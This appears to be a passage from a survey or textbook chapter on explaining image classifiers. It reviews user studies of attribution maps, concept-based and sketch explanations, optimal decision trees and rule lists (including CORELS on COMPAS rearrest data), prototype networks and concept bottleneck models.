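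The same team then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious features. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output depends on a concept the user defines with examples. A control condition showed only the predictions. The table gives median ratings.

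| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad seems to have made people somewhat more doubtful, since they rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one. But their rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant did not reject the spurious model, even after a warning. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. It probably helped that TCAV can test a suspected feature by name.

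*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explanation reveal spurious features that the user doesn't know about, and argues that some post hoc explanations may detect them effectively. This measure can show that the explanations contain the information, but not that a person looking at them would notice it. The ratings above suggest that many people would not.

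### Predicting when the classifier is right

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict when it will fail. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, examined this with nearly 1,000 participants and four methods. One was Grad-CAM, and the other three were models designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with stored examples, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

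The explanations made participants trust both correct and incorrect predictions, but were not distinct enough for them to tell which were which. This extra trust is harmful because users accept errors they might otherwise have questioned. The finding also suggests that building the explanation into the model doesn't solve the problem by itself.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how HIVE treats prototype models such as ProtoPNet. HIVE sorts the stored examples by class before showing them and hides how strongly each one matched, although many of these models use all the matches together. Participants therefore saw less information than the model used. The paper also argues that detailed ratings of vague qualities are unreliable because people use the scales differently. These are good reasons to be cautious about the prototype results, but the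 objection about hidden matches doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

Studies of attribution maps alone have also had mixed results. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Colin and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict the outputs of three classifiers, and Grad-CAM improved their predictions for only one. Another study found similar accuracy with Grad-CAM and LIME, but its 20 participants made five predictions per condition, too few to detect a moderate difference. Adebayo and colleagues describe a larger study, by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

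In their own experiment, Kares and colleagues assigned 166 graduates in information technology to see maps made by Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. About half had never used such maps, so everyone read an explanation and had to pass a comprehension test. Each participant then judged a ResNet-50 network on 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of the class's images the network labelled correctly. They also predicted whether the network would be right on each of six more photographs.

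| Maps shown | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 percentage points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 percentage points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 percentage points | 40% |

Grad-CAM users estimated the network's accuracy significantly better than LIME or guided backpropagation users. On single photographs, they did significantly better than LIME users but not significantly better than guided backpropagation users. Despite these differences, the three groups reported similar trust and satisfaction. Automated scores didn't predict the differences either. Guided backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven scores, and LIME maps that scored better on insertion went with worse estimates.

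The experiment had no group that worked without maps, so its ranking of the three methods doesn't show that any of them helped. ResNet-50 labels about three-quarters of ImageNet's validation images correctly. If the photographs in the experiment were typical, a person who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" would have been wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 37% for the Grad-CAM group. The photographs may not have been typical, so this comparison is rough.

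ResNet-50 is also an old network. Grad-CAM locates objects much less accurately on some newer transformers, so the small advantage that Kares and colleagues measured may not carry over to those models.

### Maps on chest X-rays

Radiologists could use a map to check whether a classifier used the right part of a scan. Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested how well maps would support this check in a study called CheXlocalize. According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, the study compared seven widely used attribution methods with human experts on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays, including lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. The maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the signs of disease.

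This is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but the cause of the misses is harder to determine. A map may miss the lesion because it misrepresents what the classifier uses, or because the classifier recognises sick patients by something else, such as a hospital's tag, as the ImageNet network recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon. In the second case, the map is correct and the classifier is at fault. Kares and colleagues note that researchers have criticised localization measures for failing to separate these two cases.

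An attribution map may mark a tag in the corner of an X-ray and leave the lesion blank. Covering parts of the scan and running the classifier again can help to separate the tag's effect on the classification from the lesion's.

| Score when the lesion is covered | Score when the tag is covered | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | The map is wrong |
| Unchanged | Falls | The classifier relies on the tag |
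| Falls | Falls | The classifier uses both, and the map is incomplete |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Either may be enough alone, or the classifier uses something else |

In the last case, covering both together would show whether they are redundant, like regions a and b in the toy classifier. The choice of fill can affect the result, as in any covering test.

A map with a coarse grid, such as Grad-CAM's, can also miss a small nodule that fills only part of one cell. Even a map that highlights the lesion does not prove that the classifier is sound. Adebayo and colleagues showed that maps can highlight a conspicuous mark that the network ignores, and the same could happen with a conspicuous lesion.

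### Where, but not what

Even a perfectly faithful map doesn't show which property of a highlighted region the classifier responded to, which most users want to know. If the map highlights a bird's wing, the classifier might have responded to the wing's colour, its outline or the texture of its feathers. Two classifiers might recognise a blackbird with a red patch on its wing, one by the red and the other by the shape of the patch. Both could produce the same map on a colour photograph, but only the first would fail on a black-and-white copy. A user who sees only the map can't predict which one would fail.

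In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) asked 19 participants, aged 19 to 25, to think aloud while naming facial expressions from photographs, maps and drawings. Participants described shapes and movements, such as slanted eyebrows or wrinkles on the forehead. They generally found a map unhelpful without the photograph, because it showed nothing recognisable about the face.

### Averaging maps over named parts

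One way to add meaning is to combine the map with software that divides a picture into named parts. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, calculate the average attribution within each part:

ā_i = (1/Z_i) Σ_xy M_i(x, y) A(x, y)

Hinns and Martens average the attribution map over the pixels in each part of an image and drop the sign of each average. They then rank the parts within each image and combine the rankings across many images. For the network VGG-16 and 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, the eyes had an average rank of 2.24 in the images where the software found them, ahead of the nose at 2.92 and the ears at 3.56. Without the combined rankings, a person would have to look through all 100 maps to find this pattern.

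The method can also combine evidence that SpRAy separates. SpRAy groups maps by where they are bright, so a tag whose position varies between pictures produces several groups. With the horse classifier, SpRAy put tags on upright and wide photographs into different groups. A table of named parts has a single row for the tag, wherever it appears. In a controlled test with added watermarks, the watermark's average attribution was 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the animal's mane and 0.0013 for its hooves. Hinns and Martens report that their tables can reveal such a shortcut even when it has little effect on accuracy.

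However, a part gets a row only if the software finds it. For the Chihuahua test, Hinns and Martens gave the software a list of 12 parts, which they had edited from ChatGPT's suggestions. A user who makes such a list without thinking of watermarks will not get a row for them, so the problem of unsuspected features returns. The software can choose the parts instead, but then the user relies on it to single out the watermark. Users also can't tell from a part's name which of its properties mattered. If "eyes" ranks high, the network may be responding to their colour, their roundness or the distance between them.

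### Adding concepts

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses more specific names, such as "yellow beak". A language model first lists visual attributes for each class, and segmentation software searches the images for them. For each attribute, ConEx averages the network's internal activations over segments that show it and subtracts the average over segments that show other attributes. The difference is a direction in the network's activations that represents the attribute. ConEx combines this direction with layer-wise relevance propagation to map where the attribute appears and supports the class. It then blacks out that area and records the drop in the class probability as a share of its original value.

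In a study with 58 participants, Elisha and colleagues highlighted one concept in a picture and asked which of five sets of example images matched it. Participants chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier concept methods and 20% expected from guessing. The result shows that people can recognise the concepts consistently. The study did not include ordinary attribution maps or ask anyone to predict the classifier's output, so it doesn't show that ConEx users understand the classifier better.

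The removal test also doesn't fully justify the name "yellow beak". Blacking out the beak removes its colour, shape and texture together, so a drop in probability doesn't show that yellow mattered. To test the colour, one would have to repaint the beak in another colour while keeping its shape, then run the classifier again.

Maps for models that compare images with text have a related weakness. A user can type "cat" and get a map for that word, but Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, show that the map may highlight a dog when the picture contains no cat. These models represent words as vectors, and related words point in similar directions. For methods that are linear in the word's vector, this gives

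V_cat = cos(θ) × V_dog + remainder

where V is the map for a word and θ is the angle between the two vectors. If the cosine is 0.6, the map for "cat" contains 60% of the map for "dog". Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, the average cosine was 0.59.

Bilgiç and colleagues remove the shared component from the word's vector before computing the map. They call the highlighted dog a hallucination, but the original map may be accurate, because the shared component means a dog can raise the model's score for "cat". Removing it produces a map of what is distinctive about cats, which is useful for finding a cat but no longer explains the whole score.

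### Drawing the evidence

SketchXplain replaces the map with a line drawing. For faces, Zhang and colleagues' model predicts facial movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and then uses them to predict the expression. Grad-CAM locates each movement, and the system starts its drawing from lines in the highlighted areas. It then adjusts 24 strokes over 1,000 steps to make the drawing resemble the photograph and match the predicted label, while keeping the strokes smooth.

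The team tested the sketches with 176 people, who saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose among six expressions. When images appeared for 33 milliseconds, participants matched the predicted expression more often with sketches than with photographs. Attribution maps gave the worst results.

This comparison puts the maps at a disadvantage because participants saw them without the photograph they would normally overlay. A version that showed the highlighted parts of the photograph did better than the map alone. The task also measured how quickly an image conveys an expression, and the system had partly optimised the sketches to match the label that participants were trying to name. A sketch can therefore look happy even if the classifier relied on something else. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the drawing process goes beyond the original model's computation, and they did not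 test whether sketches help people find the model's errors.

They also tried the method on skin lesions with ten people without clinical training, who looked for signs of melanoma such as an uneven shape, a ragged border and several colours. One found the maps too blurred to show the lesion's border, and thought the uneven grey of a masked photograph looked like variation in the lesion's colour. Participants found SketchXplain's lines more helpful for judging shape and border, though one said they took longer to understand than a plain outline. An earlier sketching method drew a line through the middle of a lesion, which made one participant think the lesion might be asymmetrical.

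## Decision trees and rule lists

Attribution maps, concepts and sketches mark a region of the image, but a person still has to work out what the classifier did with it. A small decision tree or rule list consists of written conditions, so a person can read which ones led to a label.

### Rules written by hand

In the 1970s, researchers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, used several hundred such rules to identify the likely cause of a serious bacterial infection and suggest antibiotics. When MYCIN requested a test result, the doctor could type "why" and see the rule that required it. After receiving the advice, the doctor could also see the rules that had led to it.

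These displays were faithful because they showed the exact rules MYCIN had used. They did not include the medical knowledge that justified the rules, so a doctor who doubted a rule had to check it elsewhere. Algorithms that learn rules from labelled cases save people most of the work of writing them, but people still have to choose the inputs.

### Growing a tree one split at a time

CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993) are the best-known algorithms for learning decision trees. Both start with all the training cases in one group, try every candidate condition, and choose the one that best separates the labels. They then repeat this on each resulting group. For a numerical input such as age, the candidate conditions are thresholds between neighbouring values in the data.

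CART usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity:

G = 1 − Σ p_k²

where p_k is the share of the group with label k. This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. Suppose ten cases, five of them positive, split as follows.

| Group | Cases | Positive | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Condition true | 6 | 5 | 0.278 |
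| Condition false | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting each new group by its size gives an impurity of 0.6 × 0.278 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.167, down from 0.5 before the split. CART chooses this split if no other condition lowers the impurity more. C4.5 instead uses entropy, which falls from 1 bit to 0.39 bits here. It also adjusts for the number of possible outcomes so that it doesn't unfairly favor conditions with many of them.

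The group of four is now pure and becomes a leaf with the label "no". Another split might separate the one negative case from the five positives in the group of six. The tree would then classify all ten cases correctly, but the extra condition might reflect an accident of this sample. CART therefore grows a large tree, then prunes branches that reduce the training error too little for the number of leaves they add. It uses cases held back from training to decide how much to prune.

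Choosing the best split at each step can miss the best tree. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two regions is bright, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either region alone leaves both groups half positive, so the impurity stays at 0.5. If a third region matches the label 60% of the time, regardless of the first two, splitting on it lowers the impurity to 0.48. The algorithm therefore splits on the third region first, and after that no single split lowers the impurity further. If the algorithm stops there, the tree is right 60% of the time. If it continues, the tree needs eight leaves to classify every case correctly, whereas a tree that ignores the third region needs only four. Pruning can't fix this because it removes branches without replacing the first split.

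Such misses matter most when the tree has to be small. Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models*, trained CART twice on a two-class problem, limiting the tree to a depth of five both times. Changing how often CART saw each training case raised its F1 score, a measure that balances missed positives against false alarms, from 63.6% to 71.9%. CART had therefore missed a better tree of the same depth when trained on the original data.

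### Searching for the best small tree

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that CART has no overall objective, only rules of thumb for splitting and pruning, and that the computers of 1984 allowed little else. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, add that a user of such methods can't tell how far the tree is from the best one. Their algorithm, GOSDT, searches for the tree that minimises

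error + λ × number of leaves

where the error is the share of training cases that the tree gets wrong, and λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. The table applies this penalty to the example with three regions.

| Tree | Error | Leaves | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.50 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Third region only | 0.40 | 2 | 0.42 |
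| Third region, then the other two | 0 | 8 | 0.08 |
| First two regions only | 0 | 4 | 0.04 |

The first split in the best tree does not reduce error by itself. GOSDT can still find this tree because it compares complete trees, and the three additional leaves together reduce error by 50 percentage points.

Trying every tree would take far too long, so GOSDT calculates a lower bound on the objective for each partly built tree. Once some leaves are final, their errors remain however the rest of the tree is built. If those errors plus the leaf penalties exceed the objective of the best tree found so far, GOSDT discards every tree that could grow from that partly built one. When different sequences of conditions select the same training cases, GOSDT solves that part of the problem only once.

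The search is still hard, and numerical inputs make it harder because each distinct value adds a possible threshold. Some algorithms shorten the search by never placing a threshold between neighbouring cases with the same label. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) shows a CART tree with 16 leaves and a GOSDT tree with nine for Monk 2, a standard test dataset. It reports that the best algorithms of the time could handle thousands of cases with tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) reports that finding the best small tree for a real dataset typically took seconds by 2025. This tree is the best for the training data, the chosen penalty and the available inputs,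 but it may not have the lowest error on new cases.

### Rule lists

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules with a default label at the end. A person classifies a case by finding the first rule whose conditions it meets and taking that rule's label.

Any rule list can be rewritten as a decision tree, and any tree as a rule list, but one form may be more compact. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) explains that lists with at most k conditions in each rule can represent everything that trees of depth k can, and more. Part of this advantage comes from the order of the rules. Each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched, so the full reason for a prediction made late in the list can be much longer than the text of the rule that made it.

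*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, which finds optimal rule lists as GOSDT finds optimal trees. CORELS minimises the training error plus a penalty for each rule, and proves that no other list made from the same candidate conditions has a lower total. On records of police stops in New York, with a penalty of 0.01, it took less than a hundredth of a second on average to find the best list and about 70 seconds to prove that it was the best.

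The best-known CORELS list predicts whether someone will be charged with a new crime within two years.

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict "yes".
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict "yes".
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict "yes".
4. Otherwise, predict "no".

The data cover 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its secret formula requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person.

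Angelino and colleagues learned a rule list from nine-tenths of the records and tested it on the remaining tenth. They did this ten times, holding back a different tenth each time. The ten lists had nearly the same rules as the one above.

| Predictor | Inputs | Average accuracy on held-back records |
|---|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | Age, sex, prior offences | 66.5% |
| COMPAS, medium or high score counted as "yes" | More than 130 | 66.0% |

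Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between rounds, so the difference between CORELS and COMPAS is negligible. Neither is very accurate. About 54% of the people were not charged again, so predicting no new charge for everyone would be right that often. The test slightly favours CORELS, which learned from the same county's records, while experts designed COMPAS without a standard learning algorithm. Still, the extra information that COMPAS requires did not make it more accurate than three or four short rules.

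Short rules are also easier to apply correctly. If 1% of entries contain a typing error and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin argues that such errors can lead to different bail or parole decisions for two otherwise identical people.

Anyone can see that the rule list above does not use race, and when Angelino and colleagues made race available to CORELS, none of the best lists included it. It is difficult to tell whether COMPAS uses race. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's results, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin objects that this model was only a surrogate. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a score that doesn't use it.

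However, reading the rules does not show how often they are wrong for different groups. Both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted rearrest more often for Black people than for white people. Angelino and colleagues suggest this could be because the Black people in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on average (4.4 compared with 2.6). That explanation would not settle whether the errors are fair. Angelino and colleagues also caution that the lists are only predictive, so a rule that uses age does not show that age causes crime. The training objective also does not account for the different harms of wrongly releasing or detaining someone.

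### What a decision path guarantees

A decision path is faithful by construction. It is also sufficient, because every input that meets its conditions gets the same label. But it can still leave out part of the input. The two-question tree for the toy classifier tests b only if a is dark, so the path omits b whenever a is not dark.

| Image (a, b, c) | Decision path | Label | Smallest sufficient reason |
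|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | a is bright | yes | "a is bright" or "b is bright" |
| (1, 0, 0) | a is bright | yes | "a is bright" |
| (0, 1, 0) | a is dark, b is bright | yes | "b is bright" |
| (0, 0, 1) | a is dark, b is dark | no | "a is dark and b is dark" |

For (1, 1, 1), the path is true and sufficient but omits b. Darkening a would not change the label, because b alone would keep it at "yes", but a reader who sees only the path might conclude that it would. For (0, 1, 0), the path includes the unnecessary condition "a is dark". Brightening a would leave the label unchanged, but a reader might think that the darkness of a counts in favour of "yes".

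The explanation a path provides also depends on the order of the tree's tests. A tree that tests b first would still give each image the same label as before, but its path for (1, 1, 1) would be "b is bright". Integrated Gradients avoids this problem and splits the credit evenly between a and b. Neither its attributions nor a single path shows that either region alone would be enough, but the whole tree does if it is small enough to read.

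Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that better training can't always remove unnecessary conditions from a tree's paths. Their example is a label that is "yes" if at least one of m features is true. Any tree that always gets this label right must test the features one after another until it finds a true one. When only the last feature tested is true, the path has m conditions, although that feature alone guarantees the label. With 20 features, 19 of the 20 conditions on this path are unnecessary.

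Redundancy is common in practice too. In the optimal sparse trees that Izza and colleagues took from earlier papers, between 55% and 75% of the paths contained at least one unnecessary condition. One such path tested five features when two were enough to determine the label. In some trees learned from more complex data, the unnecessary features outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one. Izza and colleagues warn that in a medical application, unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that determine the diagnosis.

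Their remedy is to try dropping each condition on the path in turn. If the remaining conditions still rule out every leaf with a different label, the condition is unnecessary. For (0, 1, 0), dropping "a is dark" leaves only "yes" leaves within reach, so it is removed. Dropping "b is bright" would allow the "no" leaf, so it stays. The procedure takes negligible time, but it only shortens the path, so for (1, 1, 1) it still returns "a is bright" and leaves out b.

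The tree can also show what would change the label. Izza and colleagues compare the path with every path that ends in a different label, and record which features conflict. In the toy tree, only one path leads to "no", and it requires both regions to be dark. The label for (1, 1, 1) therefore changes only if both a and b change.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That conclusion depends heavily on the definition. An unnecessary condition makes a tree's explanation longer but not false, and anyone with the tree can remove the condition with certainty, whereas an attribution map offers no comparable check.

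A person can easily do this by hand with the rearrest list. Someone aged 30 with five prior offences gets "yes" from the third rule, which is used only when the first two don't apply. But all three rules predict "yes", so their order doesn't affect the prediction, and having more than three prior offences is enough for a "yes" at any age. A "no" takes longer to explain because it requires showing that none of the three rules applies.

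### How large a tree can be

A person can understand a tree with five leaves at a glance, but the number of leaves can double with each additional level, so a tree of depth 5 can have up to 32 leaves and one of depth 10 up to 1,024. Ghose and Ravindran consider the depth limit for interpretability subjective, noting that users may disagree about whether it is 5 or 10. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two.

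Lipton's doubt about deep trees applies mainly to the model as a whole. In a tree with 1,024 leaves, someone can still follow the ten conditions on a single path, which may be all a bank customer needs to contest a decision. But an inspector who has to approve the model also needs to know how the tree treats other people and whether any of the other 1,023 paths contains a strange rule.

A smaller tree or rule list is easier to read but can make fewer distinctions. If the true pattern needs 100 leaves, a tree with 10 has to give the same label to some cases that should have different ones. On many datasets, though, a small model predicts about as well as a complex one.

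### Small changes in the data

Retraining the tree after adding a few cases can change the conditions behind its predictions. In the earlier example, one condition divided ten cases into six with five positives and four with none. Suppose a second condition divides the same cases into four cases, all positive, and six with one positive. The impurity after this split is also 0.167, so the two conditions tie.

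An eleventh case that falls into the group of six under both conditions breaks the tie. If the new case is positive, the first condition has an impurity of 0.156 and the second 0.260, so the first becomes the root. If it is negative, the numbers are reversed and the second condition becomes the root. All later splits depend on the root, so one additional case can change most decision paths even if few labels change.

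Searching for the optimal tree does not remove the problem, because many different trees may be almost equally good. Arslan and colleagues study the Rashomon set, which contains every tree whose objective is within a chosen tolerance of the best. With only ten features and a maximum depth of four, this set can contain more than a trillion trees. Their algorithm lists the trees in order, starting with the best, so users can choose one that also meets other requirements, such as fairness or leaving out a particular feature. Even if the choice is sensible, a decision path from the chosen tree is only one of many accounts that fit the data about equally well.

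A strong size penalty can make the result more stable. In the rearrest study, the lists from the ten rounds had nearly the same rules. When Angelino and colleagues limited CORELS to age and prior offences, it returned the same list every time. A smaller penalty allowed longer lists, which were less consistent. The test was mild because any two of the ten training sets shared eight-ninths of their records. Data from another county or a later year could lead to different rules.

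### Why a tree over pixels gives no useful reason

The rearrest list is readable because "age" and "prior offences" have meanings outside the model. A person can check these inputs for errors, debate their relevance, and guess what the list will predict for someone new. Rudin emphasises that building an interpretable model often takes expert knowledge, partly because someone has to construct its inputs.

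A condition such as "pixel 30,112 is brighter than 0.4" doesn't show whether the pixel belongs to a dog's ear or to the sofa behind the dog. Marking the pixel on the photograph would show its position but wouldn't explain why its brightness should indicate a dog.

Trees over pixels also handle changes in position badly. Suppose a black-and-white image of 224 by 224 pixels is labelled "yes" if at least one pixel is white. Izza and colleagues analyse this kind of label, and their analysis implies that any tree that always gets it right must have a path with 50,176 conditions, one for each pixel. A convolutional network can compute the same label with a single-weight filter followed by a maximum over all positions.

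A dog is much harder to detect than a white dot. If the dog moves slightly to the left, its ear falls on different pixels, and the conditions that tested the ear may now test the background. The tree needs separate branches for different positions, sizes and lighting, and has to learn each one from the few training images that reach it. A shallow tree doesn't have enough branches for all of them. In a tree of depth 10, each path tests at most 10 of the 150,528 numbers in a colour photograph of this size.

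Better optimisation would not solve this. The optimal-tree algorithms described in 2021 could handle tens of yes-or-no inputs, but a colour photograph with 256 possible values for each number offers about 38 million possible threshold conditions. Even if an algorithm could find the best tree, its conditions would still be about the brightness of individual pixels.

Named inputs can make a fault like the horse classifier's reliance on a photographer's tag easier to see. If one of a tree's inputs were "the picture has a source tag", the fault would appear as a condition that anyone could question. In a tree over pixels, it would appear as a series of brightness thresholds in the lower left corner, which a reader could easily miss.

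A tree with conditions such as "has a yellow beak" would give reasons that people could use, but another model, usually a neural network, first has to find the beak and judge its colour. The tree's path does not explain how that network decided that the beak was yellow.

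## Image classifiers designed to expose their reasons

Some designers build a step that people can follow into the neural network, such as comparing patches of the image with stored examples, predicting named concepts, or adding up evidence from separate parts of the image. From that step onward, the explanation and the computation are the same, but the earlier computation is often as opaque as in any other network.

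### Comparing patches with training examples

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in the training set. An ordinary convolutional network turns the image into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. ProtoPNet compares these vectors with its prototypes, ten learned vectors of the same length for each species.

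For each prototype, it finds the closest of the 49 grid vectors and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

With ε = 0.0001, for example, an exact match has a similarity of 9.2, a d² of 0.1 gives 2.4, and a d² of 1 gives 0.7. A final linear layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the similarities. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 to a prototype of the species' head and 4.4 to one of its wing.

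Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each image has a patch close to one of its own species' prototypes and far from those of other species. Each prototype then moves to the nearest grid vector from a training image of its species, so people have a real picture to look at. Finally, training adjusts the last layer and pushes the weights between a prototype and other species towards zero. This discourages reasons such as "it is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a cardinal".

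The similarities and weights are the model's actual computation, but a person sees only two patches side by side and has to guess what they have in common. The network may match two wings by their stripes while the person notices their colour. Two patches can also have similar vectors without looking alike to people. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that even JPEG compression artefacts could lead ProtoPNet to matches that made no sense to people.

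To clarify what a prototype means, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, represent each one by several training patches, so that a person can notice, for instance, that they are all the same shade of blue. They report accuracy comparable to that of existing prototype networks. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead presents a method for explaining prototypes that ProtoPNet has already learned. Both methods make the match easier to interpret, but a person must still infer its meaning, and an explanation added after training must itself be tested for faithfulness.

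The location of a match is also uncertain. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the image and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of pixels. On a 224 by 224 image, this rectangle contains at least 2,500 pixels, however small the detail that produced the match. The rectangle can also be too small, because a grid vector's receptive field may extend far beyond it, so a box around a bird's head doesn't prove that the match came from the head.

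Chen and colleagues also found that some prototypes matched patches from several species. These prototypes usually showed background, and the team could remove them automatically. Being able to find them is a benefit of the design, since an ordinary network has no list of stored patches to inspect.

### Predicting named concepts before the label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers that use a list of concepts chosen in advance. One network predicts a value for each concept, such as "black wings", and a second model predicts the label from those values alone. Training requires images that people have labelled with both the concepts and the classes.

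An invented example with three concepts and two species shows how concept scores lead to the label. Each concept contributes its predicted score times its weight for the species.

| Concept | Predicted score | Goldfinch: weight and contribution | Siskin: weight and contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.9 | 2 → 1.8 | 1 → 0.9 |
| Black wings | 0.2 | 3 → 0.6 | −1 → −0.2 |
| Streaked back | 0.6 | −1 → −0.6 | 2 → 1.2 |
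| Class score | | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The label is "siskin" by a margin of 0.1. A birdwatcher who sees that the wings are black but in shadow can change the score for black wings from 0.2 to 1. The goldfinch score then rises to 4.2, the siskin score falls to 1.1, and the label becomes "goldfinch". A reader can also calculate from the weights that any score above 0.225 for black wings changes the label if the other two concept scores stay fixed.

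Koh and colleagues tested this design on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. They also tested it on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical signs such as bone spurs to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. A single linear layer predicts the bird species from the concepts, as in the example. A small three-layer network predicts arthritis severity from the clinical signs, so a person can change the concepts and see how the prediction changes but can't read the rule from a table of weights.

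They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training teaches the label model from the true concept values.
- Sequential training teaches it from the values that the finished concept network predicts.
- Joint training adjusts both parts together to reduce the errors in the concepts and the labels.

On the X-rays, the sequential and joint models had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.418 grades, slightly lower than a standard network's 0.441. Correcting two concepts lowered the error to about 0.3. The team took the corrections from recorded labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well a radiologist would do with the model.

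The bottleneck also helped when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scenery for training, then shuffled the scenery for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the joint bottleneck model misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears in front of several backgrounds and is less strongly tied to any one. Still, the 48.2% error rate suggests that the concept network also relied partly on the background.

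### When a concept score contains something else

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose goldfinches and siskins both have yellow breasts, and a jointly trained network gives goldfinches a score of 0.95 for "yellow breast" and siskins 0.85. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept predictions look perfect. But a label model that computes 40 × (score − 0.9) gets 2 for every goldfinch and −2 for every siskin, which separates the two species. The stated reason is the yellow breast, although both species have one. Correcting a siskin's score to the true value of 1 would raise the result to 4, and the model would classify the bird as a goldfinch.

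In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage on the knee X-rays by training models with only one concept each. A model limited to a single clinical sign should perform poorly. The table shows the root mean square error with one such concept and with all ten.

| Model | Tenth concept only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |
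| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Label model given the true concept values | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a model using one supposed concept did almost as well as a model using all ten, so that concept must have carried much more information than the clinical sign it was named after. Independent training removed most of this advantage because the label model learned only from the true concept values. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three training schemes that works as intended.

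If the true values of all ten concepts were known, the error would be only 0.16 (last column). Most of the error in the complete models therefore comes from predicting the concepts, a step that a concept bottleneck doesn't explain.

Margeloiu and colleagues also computed attribution maps for "wing pattern" and found that they covered the whole bird, even with independent training. They acknowledge that existing attribution methods may be unsuitable for concepts, so the maps are weak evidence that the network uses more than the wing. But it plausibly does, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels. A network could therefore identify the species from the beak and infer the wing pattern from that.

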